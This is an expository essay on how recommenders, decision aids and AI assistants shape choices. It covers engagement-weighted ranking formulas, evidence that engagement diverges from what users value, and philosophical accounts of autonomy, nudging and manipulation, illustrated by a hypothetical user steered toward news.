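# User autonomy and viewpoint diversity in the design of AI recommenders and decision aids

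## Recommenders, decision aids and the values at stake

A recommender is a system that selects and orders items for a particular user, such as the posts in a Facebook feed, the next video on YouTube or the products on an Amazon page. Billions of people now use modern recommenders, which developed from filtering programs of the 1990s. Two other kinds of AI system can also influence people's choices. A decision aid gives a prediction or advice to a person who is meant to make the decision. For example, software may estimate for a doctor how likely a patient is to return to hospital. An AI assistant is a conversational language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers, advises, drafts or acts for a user.

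All of these systems are useful because they save people the work of going through the options themselves. But whoever narrows the options has some influence over the choice, which raises two concerns. One is autonomy, a person's capacity to form their own judgements and act on values they endorse on reflection. The other is the diversity of viewpoints and cultures, because a small number of systems now narrow the options for a large part of the world.

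### One request through a recommender

The main difference between a recommender and a search engine is that users don't have to ask a recommender for anything in particular. Opening the app is enough to send a request. This matters for news because, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, readers cannot search for an event they have not heard of. What happens after the request is broadly known, although each platform keeps many details private. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a common sequence, pieced together from company posts, engineers' papers, press investigations and leaked documents.

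Automated filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. Too many items remain to examine closely, so a quick, rough filter selects a set of candidates. On a network where people follow one another, many candidates are recent posts from followed accounts. Elsewhere the filter is often a smaller version of the main ranking model that uses less compute. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a short-video platform that narrows billions of videos to hundreds of candidates.

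Next comes the ranking. For each candidate, a model estimates how likely this user is to respond in various ways: to like the item, reply to it, share it, watch it to the end. Observed behaviour of this kind goes by the name of engagement. A formula then combines the estimates into one score:

score = w₁ × Pr(like) + w₂ × Pr(reply) + w₃ × Pr(share) + …

Here Pr(like) is the estimated probability that the user will like the item if it appears on their screen, and each w is a weight that sets how much that response counts. Thorburn and colleagues call the formula a value model. Their simplified example, which Brown (2026) reprints in *Recommended Selves*, weights a like at 1, a comment at 3 and a share at 10, and subtracts ten times the probability that the item is clickbait. The clickbait term is unrelated to the user's behaviour. Such terms are normal, since no real platform ranks by engagement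 alone.

Companies seldom publish their actual weights. The social network X is an exception. In August 2026 it released the code behind its "For You" feed, according to Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*. Social Media Today listed some of the weights in the code: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for reporting the post. Suppose the model has produced the following estimates for one user and two posts. (The probabilities are invented, and the real formula has about sixty terms.)

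| Response | Weight | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 4% |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| **Score** | | **0.117** | **0.143** |

Post B ranks first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and five times as likely to report it. If the weight on a like is doubled from 0.5 to 1, post A scores 0.167 and post B scores 0.163, so post A ranks first even though the user and the posts are the same.

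*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through X's code, explains that the weights multiply probabilities estimated for one viewer, and that the formula does not count the likes or reports a post has already received. When the weights came out, some people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to make any difference. The weights also change. According to Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the penalty for the "not interested" button grew from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by December, by which time the weight of a like had risen to 0.708.

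The model scores each item on its own, so the top of the list may consist of ten posts about the same outrage. A last stage therefore rearranges the list. In X's code, an author's top-scoring post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, the one after that 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. The code also moves the occasional little-seen post up the list to find out how people respond to it (a form of exploration), and a final step lowers the scores of posts that resemble others already chosen. The code selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows the user 35, keeping the other 15 as spares in case later checks remove some.

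### Where the objective enters

An objective is the quantity that a system is trained or tuned to maximize, and it is hard to identify in a pipeline like this. The prediction models are trained for accuracy, but even a perfectly accurate estimate of whether someone will reply to a post does not show whether replying is a good use of their evening. That judgement is made when the weights are set. Sometimes employees set them by hand, and sometimes an algorithm adjusts them to raise a single overriding measure, such as retention, the share of users who keep coming back.

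Other systems have no visible weights. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by academics and industry veterans, describes recommenders in which the company assigns a value to each kind of past behaviour and then trains a neural network to predict the value of showing a given item. In these systems, the objective is contained in the labels on the training data.

Both designs are shaped by the measures a company uses to judge its staff. If a team is rewarded for increasing usage this quarter, it will tend to keep changes that raise usage and drop those that lower it, whatever the feed's stated purpose. The people who define those measures therefore have considerable power over what everyone else sees, which is why Stray and colleagues suggest that users and other affected groups may need a say in choosing the measures.

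### Decision aids and AI assistants

Someone using a recommender may only be choosing how to spend ten minutes on their phone. A decision aid gives a single prediction to a person who has to answer for the result. For example, a hospital's software might give a patient a 30% chance of readmission within a month. The doctor may know that the patient's daughter, a nurse, has just moved in with him, and may discharge him anyway, but will have to explain that decision if it goes badly.

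Someone chose what a decision aid predicts and the level of risk at which it shows a warning, but its objective is harder to see than a recommender's because a prediction looks like a plain statement of fact. If the aid predicts hospital readmission, for example, a patient who gets worse but cannot afford to come back counts as a success. The typical dangers are different too. A doctor can defer to a prediction that her own judgement would have led her to doubt, or dismiss a good one, and a design that guards against one error may well encourage the other.

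An AI assistant composes a new answer to whatever the user asks, such as "should I take the job in Leeds?", rather than choosing from a stock of items or addressing a fixed question. It still selects which considerations to include and which to put first. The options it leaves out are usually not recorded anywhere, whereas a recommender's discarded candidates remain in a log. The assistant's objective comes from training, when developers reward some kinds of answer over others, and from the written instructions that companies give it. Unlike most feeds, an assistant can ask users what they care about before it recommends anything.

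The boundaries between recommenders, decision aids and AI assistants are not sharp. A shopping assistant that ranks kettles is a recommender with a conversational interface, and an assistant that gives a doctor a second opinion acts as a decision aid. The important questions in each case are who selects, who decides, and whether the person can see enough of the selection to disagree with it.

### Autonomy in three parts

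Philosophers disagree about what autonomy consists of. In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) sort the main accounts but don't choose between them, because they think each gets something right. Their survey suggests three working components of autonomy.

People need *adequate options*, meaning real opportunities to act, and these depend on their surroundings. Many options can still be inadequate, since a thousand nearly identical videos may leave someone with less of a choice than five different ones.

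*Understanding.* An autonomous person can understand and respond to the reasons for and against what they are doing. When they use a recommender or an assistant, this includes having some idea of why it showed them a particular item or gave them particular advice. A user who mistakes a paid placement for an impartial suggestion is missing a reason relevant to the choice.

*Values one endorses.* The person should recognise the motive behind the act as their own. Brown gives the example of a lawyer who chose the profession to please her parents but deep down wants to be a painter. She has options and may fully understand her situation, but her life doesn't fit her second-order desires, which are her desires about which desires to have.

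Each part can fail while the others hold. Someone still scrolling at one in the morning, wishing she would stop, has plenty of alternatives and understands what the app is doing. A patient whose doctor recommends exactly the treatment he would have wanted may not know that software had removed two others from the list.

This definition allows for outside influence. People pick up their values from parents, friends and the place they live, and Bonicalzi and colleagues call it naïve to imagine a self isolated from these influences. They also grant that filtering can help people with limited time and attention choose more in line with their own goals, by removing irrelevant options. Judging a system therefore depends mainly on the kind of influence it has, and manipulation is the clearest example of a bad kind.

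Bonicalzi and colleagues also distinguish autonomy as a capacity from the right to be treated as someone who has it. A design can violate that right without impairing the capacity. For example, a website designed to mislead its visitors wrongs even an experienced user who sees through the trick and whose judgement is unharmed. A designer could therefore run a careful test, find no change in what users believe or choose, and still have built something disrespectful.

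### Three kinds of diversity

People who call for more diversity in feeds may mean more variety within one person's list, bigger differences between people's lists, or more variety in what a society as a whole produces. Increasing one of these does not necessarily increase the others.

Suppose people in a town are arguing about a congestion charge. Ana, Ben and Chloe each read two posts about it and then write one of their own.

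| | Ana reads | Ben reads | Chloe reads | The three then write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted feeds | for, for | against, against | for, for | for, against, for |
| Mixed feeds | for, against | for, against | for, against | for, for, for |

Switching from sorted to mixed feeds puts both viewpoints in every list, where before no list had both, so variety within lists rises from zero to the maximum. But Ben's list used to differ completely from his neighbours', and now all three are the same. The town's residents also now write from one viewpoint instead of two. The change would look like a success to a designer who checked only whether each resident saw both sides, and like a loss to one who read only the last column.

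The outcome in that column is not inevitable. Ben could read both sides and stay opposed, in which case the town's output would not change. If he does switch, the table doesn't show why, which is what we would most want to know. He may have met a good argument, or he may have noticed that posts in favour of the charge get more replies. The counts are the same either way, but he is exercising his autonomy only if the argument persuaded him.

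The last stage of a recommender works on one list at a time, so it can directly improve only variety within lists. Even there it may miss the kind of variety that matters, since two posts by different authors on different subjects can promote the same politics. What a society produces depends on a longer feedback loop, in which writers and video makers notice what gets shown and make more of it. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) describe recommenders as part of an ecosystem that connects users, content providers and advertisers, and they criticize most practical systems for optimizing each user's recommendations in isolation. AI assistants can have a similar gap between variety within an answer and variety across users, because a model could give ten million people the same balanced answer to a question.

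### What a system should aim at

Stray and colleagues ask what a recommender should maximise, if not engagement. A ranking needs some objective, and a list of things to avoid does not supply one. A rule against false news, for example, does not determine which true stories to show. Designers cannot avoid the choice by showing the newest posts first, because that is also a ranking rule, and Moehring and colleagues note that it rewards spam-like behaviour.

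Moehring and colleagues argue that platforms should aim for long-term user value, which they define by people's "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations". This seems right but incomplete, because someone has to work out what each person's aspirations are, and in practice the company will do that from data.

Stray and colleagues raise a difficult case. Suppose a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research shows that dieting videos are bad for such people, but the user asks for them. Supplying the videos respects the user's stated wish but may harm them, while quietly withholding the videos overrules the user because of a diagnosis that nobody has discussed with them.

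Nearly every design choice about feeds, decision aids and assistants raises the same difficulty, though usually with less at stake. Designers have to choose what a system should aim at if it is to serve people without deciding for them. This requires settling whose judgement counts when a person's clicks, stated wishes and long-term interests conflict. Designers then have to find a way to measure the chosen aim, because a ranking formula needs numerical inputs.

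## Why an engagement score is a poor measure of what people value

Engagement is easy to put into a ranking formula because a model can readily estimate the probability of a click. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that a goal such as keeping users entertained doesn't determine which post to show next. This convenience doesn't justify ranking by engagement from the user's point of view, though. The usual justification is that clicks and watch time show what people want, and that getting what they want is good for them.

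### From clicks to preferences to welfare

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. What users do with items reveals which items they prefer.
2. People are better off the more they get what they prefer.
3. So a recommender that predicts what users will do, and ranks by it, makes them better off.

Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that this justification is defective. In their view, research on recommenders treats preference satisfaction as the measure of welfare but has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. They argue that most of this research lacks a theory of which preferences matter for welfare and instead appeals vaguely to economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They also doubt that recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter.

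Philosophers dispute premise 2. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) contrasts it with theories on which welfare consists in mental states such as happiness, and theories on which it consists in having certain goods, such as health and friendship, whether or not the person wants them. A defender of premise 2 can reasonably say that only informed preferences count, meaning the ones a person would have if they knew the relevant facts. But that makes premise 1 harder to believe, because people click on a headline before they have read the article, so the click shows at most what they wanted while uninformed.

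*Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) suggests that recommenders can serve people's preferences. In this experiment, Schleef elicited participants' preferences and then had them make choices with personalised recommendations. When the algorithm optimised only the user's utility, people chose options with a higher expected value. Schleef knew what participants wanted before they received recommendations, but social media platforms rarely have comparable information about their users. Khosrowi and Beck's critique is therefore stronger against using engagement as evidence of welfare than against the idea that recommenders should serve preferences.

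### One user, two selves

Suppose a user watches video A for 10 minutes and video B for 6, and on reflection A is worth 2 to her and B is worth 5. Ranking by watch time puts A first. If she could have spent the time on something worth 0.3 a minute, watching A leaves her 1 worse off, because 10 minutes of the alternative would have been worth 3, while watching B leaves her 3.2 better off.

A well-meaning platform can mistake engagement for what people value. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to think the guest wanted more.

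In their model, two selves share one user. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides. The reflective self also looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all, and the model measures welfare by its preferences. Four quantities matter:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
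- *W* is the value of what the user would otherwise do in the time an item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v − W from each. After that it wants to leave, but the user keeps going for as long as each item hooks the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Therefore:

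expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If expected welfare would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. With W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, the formulas give these results:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.50 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

Someone watching only session length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with zero welfare. Session length alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which better content produces equally long sessions. If moreishness (p) stays at zero and better content raises q to about 0.86, sessions are still 7.3 items long, but the user's welfare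 is 3.67.

The platform in this model is meant to make its users happy and has no advertising to sell. A browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed on the user's behalf would make the same mistake if it could learn only from behaviour. So changing the business model would not be enough to solve the problem.

Ranking by engagement comes close to the best possible result if no item is very moreish and all are worth about the same. Some moreishness can even be good for users, if the more moreish items are also sufficiently better. But engagement can mislead even when the impulsive self plays no part, for instance if a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough.

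The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are what a person values, which is open to challenge. Someone may sincerely say she wants documentaries and still be happy with cat videos. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements, partly because people may give the answer they think the questioner wants. But the model implies that some choices are better evidence of what people value than others. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits should be better evidence than minutes watched, although people also open apps out of habit, which the model leaves out.

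By that test, engagement ranking does fairly well. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Several platforms had kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for long periods. Those users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back. In 2020 experiments, such feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

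Ranking by engagement alone does less well over time than ranking that also accounts for quality. Facebook removed some of the quality terms, such as penalties for clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered by three months. Companies typically run experiments for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch a feature, so they could easily have misjudged the long-term effect in both cases.

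### What Twitter's ranking selected

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether people want the tweets that an engagement ranking shows them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in shuffled order. Because participants had chosen the accounts in the comparison feed, their choice of whom to follow could not by itself explain a difference in ratings between the two feeds.

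The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings normally vary. A difference of 0.2 is small.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards an opposing political side | +0.24 |
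| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, so engagement does give some information about what they want, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and rating twenty tweets in a survey is not much like scrolling, so the exact effect sizes may not apply to ordinary use.

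As an alternative to engagement ranking, Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person said they most wanted to see. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Giving people what they say they want may therefore reduce viewpoint diversity.

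This drawback may be avoidable. The algorithm had picked half of the available tweets for engagement, so they may have included few civil ones from the other side. In a variant, when readers wanted tweets equally, the researchers favored those without hostility. That feed had much less hostile content, without increasing readers' exposure to their own side.

A newer study of the same platform, now called X, suggests that the gap between engagement and values comes from how the algorithm selects posts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm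 promoted from among those posts had a slight negative correlation with the users' own (−0.15).

Likes and reposts agreed with people's stated values, but replies hardly did. People often reply to argue, and the ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to code that Twitter published in 2023. A user who argues with posts she dislikes may therefore be shown more of them. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and the study did not test it by changing the weights. The mismatch was also much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. How badly engagement misrepresents someone's values seems to depend on what else is on the platform.

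### Errors that fall on minority tastes

Even a recommender with the right aim has to estimate what each user likes, and its errors can favour the majority. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 900 prefer football videos and 100 prefer chess. The system relies on a signal that mislabels 20% of each group, so it labels 80 chess fans correctly but also labels 180 football fans as chess fans. Most people with the chess label therefore prefer football. If the system shows each person the videos that person probably prefers, it shows football to all 1,000.

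*Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) studies this effect for signals in general. In a more realistic case, the signal is a number on a continuous scale with bell-curve noise. If the noise's standard deviation is half the distance between the two groups' averages, only 6% of users receive chess videos, although 10% want them. The system serves 98% of football fans correctly, but only 46% of chess fans. Chess fans do worse as the noise grows, even though the measurement is equally noisy for both groups.

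Haupt's general theorem, that minority content never reaches more people than the minority contains when errors are symmetric between the groups, is too strong. If the chess signal misclassifies only 5% of each group, it labels 95 of the 100 chess fans and 45 of the 900 football fans as chess fans, and all 140 get chess. Haupt shows that lopsided errors can push minority content to as much as twice the minority's share of the population. So noisy measurement can concentrate recommendations without any bias or commercial motive, but it does not always do so. Where it does, the error may persist, because chess fans who never see chess can't click on it.

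### Weights, constraints and surveys

A designer who distrusts a single engagement score can add other things to it. With the two videos from earlier, a weighted sum might be:

score = minutes watched + λ × value on reflection

Video A scores 10 + 2λ and video B scores 6 + 5λ, so B ranks higher once the weight λ is greater than 4/3. Finding good weights is difficult even for a company that only wants users to keep returning. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the experiments have to be large and long, so platforms can try only a few combinations of weights. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise, but differences between users bias them.

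The designer might instead use a constraint, maximising value subject to diversity of at least c, a minimum that no amount of value can override. Suppose a feed has two slots, and the candidates are football videos worth 5 and 4 and a video about the local council worth 3. Without a constraint, the feed shows both football videos, for a total of 9. If it must cover at least two subjects, it shows the better football video and the council video, for a total of 8.

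A bonus of 1.5 for each subject covered would lead to the same choice. But if the council video were worth only 1, the bonus would be too small to keep it in the selection, whereas the constraint would still include it and reduce the total value from 9 to 6. Constraints therefore suit requirements that a designer is unwilling to trade away, but they risk filling slots with things nobody wants.

A recommender can use welfare as a constraint on what it suggests. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) simulates 250 people choosing activities in a city. One version of its recommender starts from signals such as popularity and proximity, then filters suggestions by the probability that they will leave the person better off. Another filters by expected regret. A real platform would still need a way to estimate these quantities.

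The most direct way to learn what people value is to ask them. A platform can ask a small random sample of users a question such as "Was this video worth your time?", then train a model to predict everyone else's answers and use the predictions in the ranking. A random sample represents users better than clicks do, because a small minority of users often accounts for most of the clicks. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys about individual items, but KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, found the practice "far from pervasive" in content recommendation.

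The predictions are often poor. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the model accounted for roughly 4% of the variation. When predictions are this noisy, users with unusual tastes are likely to get ones that suit the majority, which is the problem Haupt describes.

The choice of survey question also matters. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three questions on a video feed in 18 countries. Asking people how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen raised the accuracy of predictions about who would come back the next day from 78% to 83%. Asking whether the video was worth their time made no difference, and asking whether it matched their interests made almost none.

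Meta's researchers adjusted the live ranking using predicted answers to the question about returning. The system raises a video's score by a fixed amount if the predicted probability of a positive answer is above 0.76, and lowers the score in proportion to the shortfall if the probability is below 0.38. Videos in between keep their original score. In a 14-day experiment, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%, reports of bad content fell by 1.36%, and sessions per user rose by 0.03%.

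Users seem to have been served slightly better. But Bakhshi and colleagues designed the question to predict return visits, so the survey refines the engagement objective more than it replaces it. Their comparison is also evidence against using retention as a measure of value. If knowing whether a video was worth someone's time doesn't help predict whether they will return, a platform that optimises for return visits has little reason to show people videos worth their time.

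### Who sets the weights

Each of these alternatives requires someone to choose a weight, a minimum or the wording of a question. One objection is that this lets employees decide what is good for users, whereas an engagement score lets users decide through their behaviour.

But using a single metric involves the same choice. Ranking by watch time alone sets λ to zero, which for the two videos means judging that four extra minutes of viewing matter more than three extra points of value. Stray and colleagues observe that combining many people's votes and viewing times to rank items for someone else already aggregates preferences, even if nobody designed it to. They add that a formal vote would still leave designers responsible, since somebody has to decide what people vote on.

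The reply shows that an engagement score is not neutral, but it doesn't show that a company's staff are the right people to set the weights. A single metric also has the advantage that outsiders can understand it and check whether the company is following it. With a formula of sixty terms, the company has many more places to favour its own interests unnoticed. Publishing the weights would help, though users would still have no say in them. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. It made that value judgement on its users' behalf, as it had when it first gave comments and shares a weight.

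## When steering someone's choices is wrong

Every ranking influences people, because some item has to come first and few people reach the bottom of the list. *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2016) cites a report that the average Facebook user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at 300. Any order would have affected which 300 the user saw, so a rule against influencing users would ban all recommenders. A workable rule has to be about steering, which means influencing someone towards an outcome chosen by another person or set by a system's objective. Even steering is sometimes welcome, as when a good teacher steers a student.

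Suppose Nadia opens a video app after work to watch clips about celebrities. In January the company starts ranking long news reports higher in her feed. A report on pension reform would make her leave, so the ranking model begins with one about an actor's divorce settlement, moves on to a strike by film crews, and reaches labour law in March. Whenever she skips a report, the next one is a little closer to her old taste. By June most of her feed is news, and when the app asks, she says sincerely that she prefers it to what she used to watch. Nobody has told her about the change. She can still search for celebrity videos, and she can delete the app at any time. The company now earns more from her because advertisers pay more to appear next to these reports.

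Arguably, the company did Nadia a favour but should have told her. Philosophers have proposed several tests of wrongful influence, and applying them to her case gives conflicting results.

### Endorsing one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt's test concerns how a person's desires fit together. His example is an unwilling addict, who takes a drug while wishing he did not want it. The addict is, in a phrase Brown quotes, a "passive bystander to the forces that move him". Brown argues that the design of recommenders puts many users in a milder version of this position, because the systems learn mainly from behaviour.

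Brown also cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set limits on their own phone use that they could not easily override. Although nobody paid them to, 78% set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. Many people evidently wish they were less drawn to what is on their phones.

How we should judge Nadia's case seems to depend on what she wanted in January. If she had been telling herself for years that she ought to follow the news, the app brought her viewing into line with her second-order desires, which Brown would count as a gain in authenticity. But she may have been entirely happy with celebrities. Either way, she endorses her taste for news by June, so we can't tell the two histories apart if we test only whether her desires at that point fit together.

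Gerald Dworkin, who also explained autonomy through people's capacity to reflect on their desires, added that this reflection must itself be free of manipulation and deception. This seems right, but it means that we cannot infer from Nadia's endorsement that nobody manipulated her, because we would have to know that already before giving her endorsement any weight.

Other philosophers judge autonomy by how someone responds to reasons. If Nadia would stop watching a channel if she learned that it made up stories, her new habit is under her control in a way that a compulsion is not. Bonicalzi and colleagues think this approach handles hard cases better than endorsement theories, which have trouble explaining what is wrong with an addict who is glad to be one. But they add that its supporters struggle to say, without being arbitrary, which causes of a belief or desire undermine autonomy and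 which are just part of life, such as a grandmother shaping someone's tastes without asking by always having the radio news on.

### Having enough options

Joseph Raz argued that autonomy requires an adequate range of options. He imagined a man who falls into a pit and spends the rest of his life there with enough food. The man can make many choices, such as when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, but none that could shape his life.

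Nadia has far more options than someone in the pit. She can search for celebrity videos, and other apps are full of them. On the liberal view that Yeung describes, people usually can't complain merely because someone else's actions have reduced their options. If I take the last seat at the bar, you have to stand or drink elsewhere, but I haven't wronged you. Yeung notes an exception, taken from Raz, for pervasive choices, which affect much of a person's life. An evening's entertainment hardly qualifies, but what someone knows about public affairs might if the app is her only source of news.

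The test works well for identifying steering that traps people, but it doesn't explain the feeling that the company should have told Nadia what it was doing. Raz did not expect it to, since he listed independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation, as a separate condition.

### Influence that people cannot see

On one account, which Brown takes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, manipulation is hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to steer them towards the manipulator's ends. Their example is a leaked Facebook strategy document. According to it, the company could work out from posts and pictures when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless", and an advertiser with that information could time its offers to match. Facebook has denied targeting people in this way.

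The secrecy matters more than the vulnerability. If the company had tried to change Nadia's viewing openly, it could have shown her a banner arguing that people who follow the news get better pay deals, which would be persuasion. It could also have locked the celebrity videos until she had watched ten minutes of headlines, which would be closer to coercion. She might have resented either, but she would have known what was happening and could have argued, complied or left. Because the company hid its influence, she doesn't know she has a decision to make.

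"Hidden" is better read as meaning that the influence defeats an assumption Nadia reasonably relies on. It can't just mean that she doesn't understand how the ranking works, because nobody understands everything that affects their choices. Nadia assumes that her feed roughly follows her taste, but it has been moving ahead of her taste and changing it. By this test the company manipulated her. Her being pleased in June doesn't change that, since people can be manipulated into good decisions.

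The definition of manipulation as hidden influence matters in practice because laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act prohibit manipulative design, but it faces two difficulties. One is that some influence works in full view. Regular gamblers know why casinos have no clocks, and they still lose track of time. An app that starts the next video automatically hides nothing, so autoplay isn't manipulation under this definition, however hard people find it to stop watching. Defenders of the definition can reply that open pressure may be wrong for some other reason. That is fair, but the definition still leaves out much of what people dislike about feeds. The participants who limited their own phone use presumably already knew that their phones were tempting.

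The other difficulty is intention. Perhaps nobody at the company planned to change Nadia's taste. Engineers trained the model to raise revenue, news brought in more revenue, and her feed shifted toward it. If manipulation requires someone who means to influence her covertly, she wasn't manipulated, even though her six months were the same as if someone had planned them. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as careless influence. Roughly, the manipulator wants a result and doesn't care whether the method gives the other person any reason to go along with it. That definition fits a revenue-trained feed well, but it may be too broad, since it would also cover a good deal of ordinary advertising. Some critics of advertising would accept that implication.

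### Nudges that adjust to the individual

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably changes their behaviour without forbidding anything or significantly changing their financial incentives. The usual example is putting fruit in front of chocolate cake. Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for a nudge that software continually adjusts to the individual, and explains it by comparing a speed hump with Google Maps. Drivers can ignore either, but the hump is the same for everyone, including ambulances, while Google Maps responds to a missed turn with a new suggestion based on the car's position and current traffic.

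In Yeung's account, data also flow back to the company, which can use them for other purposes, and the adjustments draw on patterns across the whole population as well as the individual's own behaviour. Nadia got the report on the film strike after the one on the divorce settlement because that sequence had worked on people like her. When she skipped a report, she did more to improve the next attempt than to resist the plan.

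Yeung calls this form of power extraordinarily strong, but bases that claim more on how the systems work than on measured effects. Targeted advertising, which works in a similar way, usually has only a small chance of changing what any one person does. Even small effects are a concern at scale, however. A speed hump affects a car or two at a time, whereas one change to a ranking formula affects everyone who opens the app. If the company's plan works on only 1% of its 20 million users, 200,000 people now follow the news through reports that it selected. Even if none of them has a serious complaint, it may be wrong for a few executives to have that much influence over what a country pays attention to, and telling each user about it would not fix that.

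### The case for steering

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudging on the grounds that some influence is unavoidable. Whatever order a cafeteria manager puts the food in will change what people buy, even if she gives it no thought. They argue that she should therefore choose an arrangement that leaves customers better off "as judged by themselves", and keep the cake on sale for anyone who wants it. The same goes for default settings, which take effect when someone does nothing. Sunstein and Paul (2024), in *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*, connect this standard with the liberal tradition because it makes the chooser's judgement authoritative. This respects the chooser's judgement and may also promote welfare, since people are in a unique position to know whether a choice has made them better off.

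The argument is stronger for recommenders than for cafeterias, because a person can look over all the food on a counter but not a billion videos. Without some filter, Nadia would be choosing at random. Bonicalzi and colleagues think that well-matched suggestions can support autonomy, whether autonomy means endorsing one's desires or responding to reasons.

Brown adds another benefit: recommendations can teach people about themselves. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist it described as "sapphic". The recommendations prompted the question, but she answered it herself. People can also draw false lessons from what they are shown. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women because of the neighbourhood she lives in. She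 wrongly concludes that she must still behave like a conservative Muslim woman, and pulls away from her family. Nadia could make a similar mistake by deciding that she has always been a serious person underneath, when her feed changed because of the price of advertising.

The argument from unavoidability also proves less than it seems to, because steering can be avoided even though influence can't. A cafeteria manager who arranges the food in the order customers have asked for, or by drawing lots, still affects what they eat without directing them to anything she has picked. She has even less need to watch each customer's hesitations and rearrange the counter until they buy the salad. The need for some ranking therefore justifies having one, and perhaps a thoughtful one, but not a six-month plan for Nadia.

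### When the judgement comes from the steering

Nadia says she is better off, so by the standard of her own judgement she is. But the company partly shaped the person making that judgement. If the app had steered her to livestreams of people opening packs of trading cards, she might now be praising those instead. If later approval were enough to justify steering, a system would do better by this standard the more completely it changed people.

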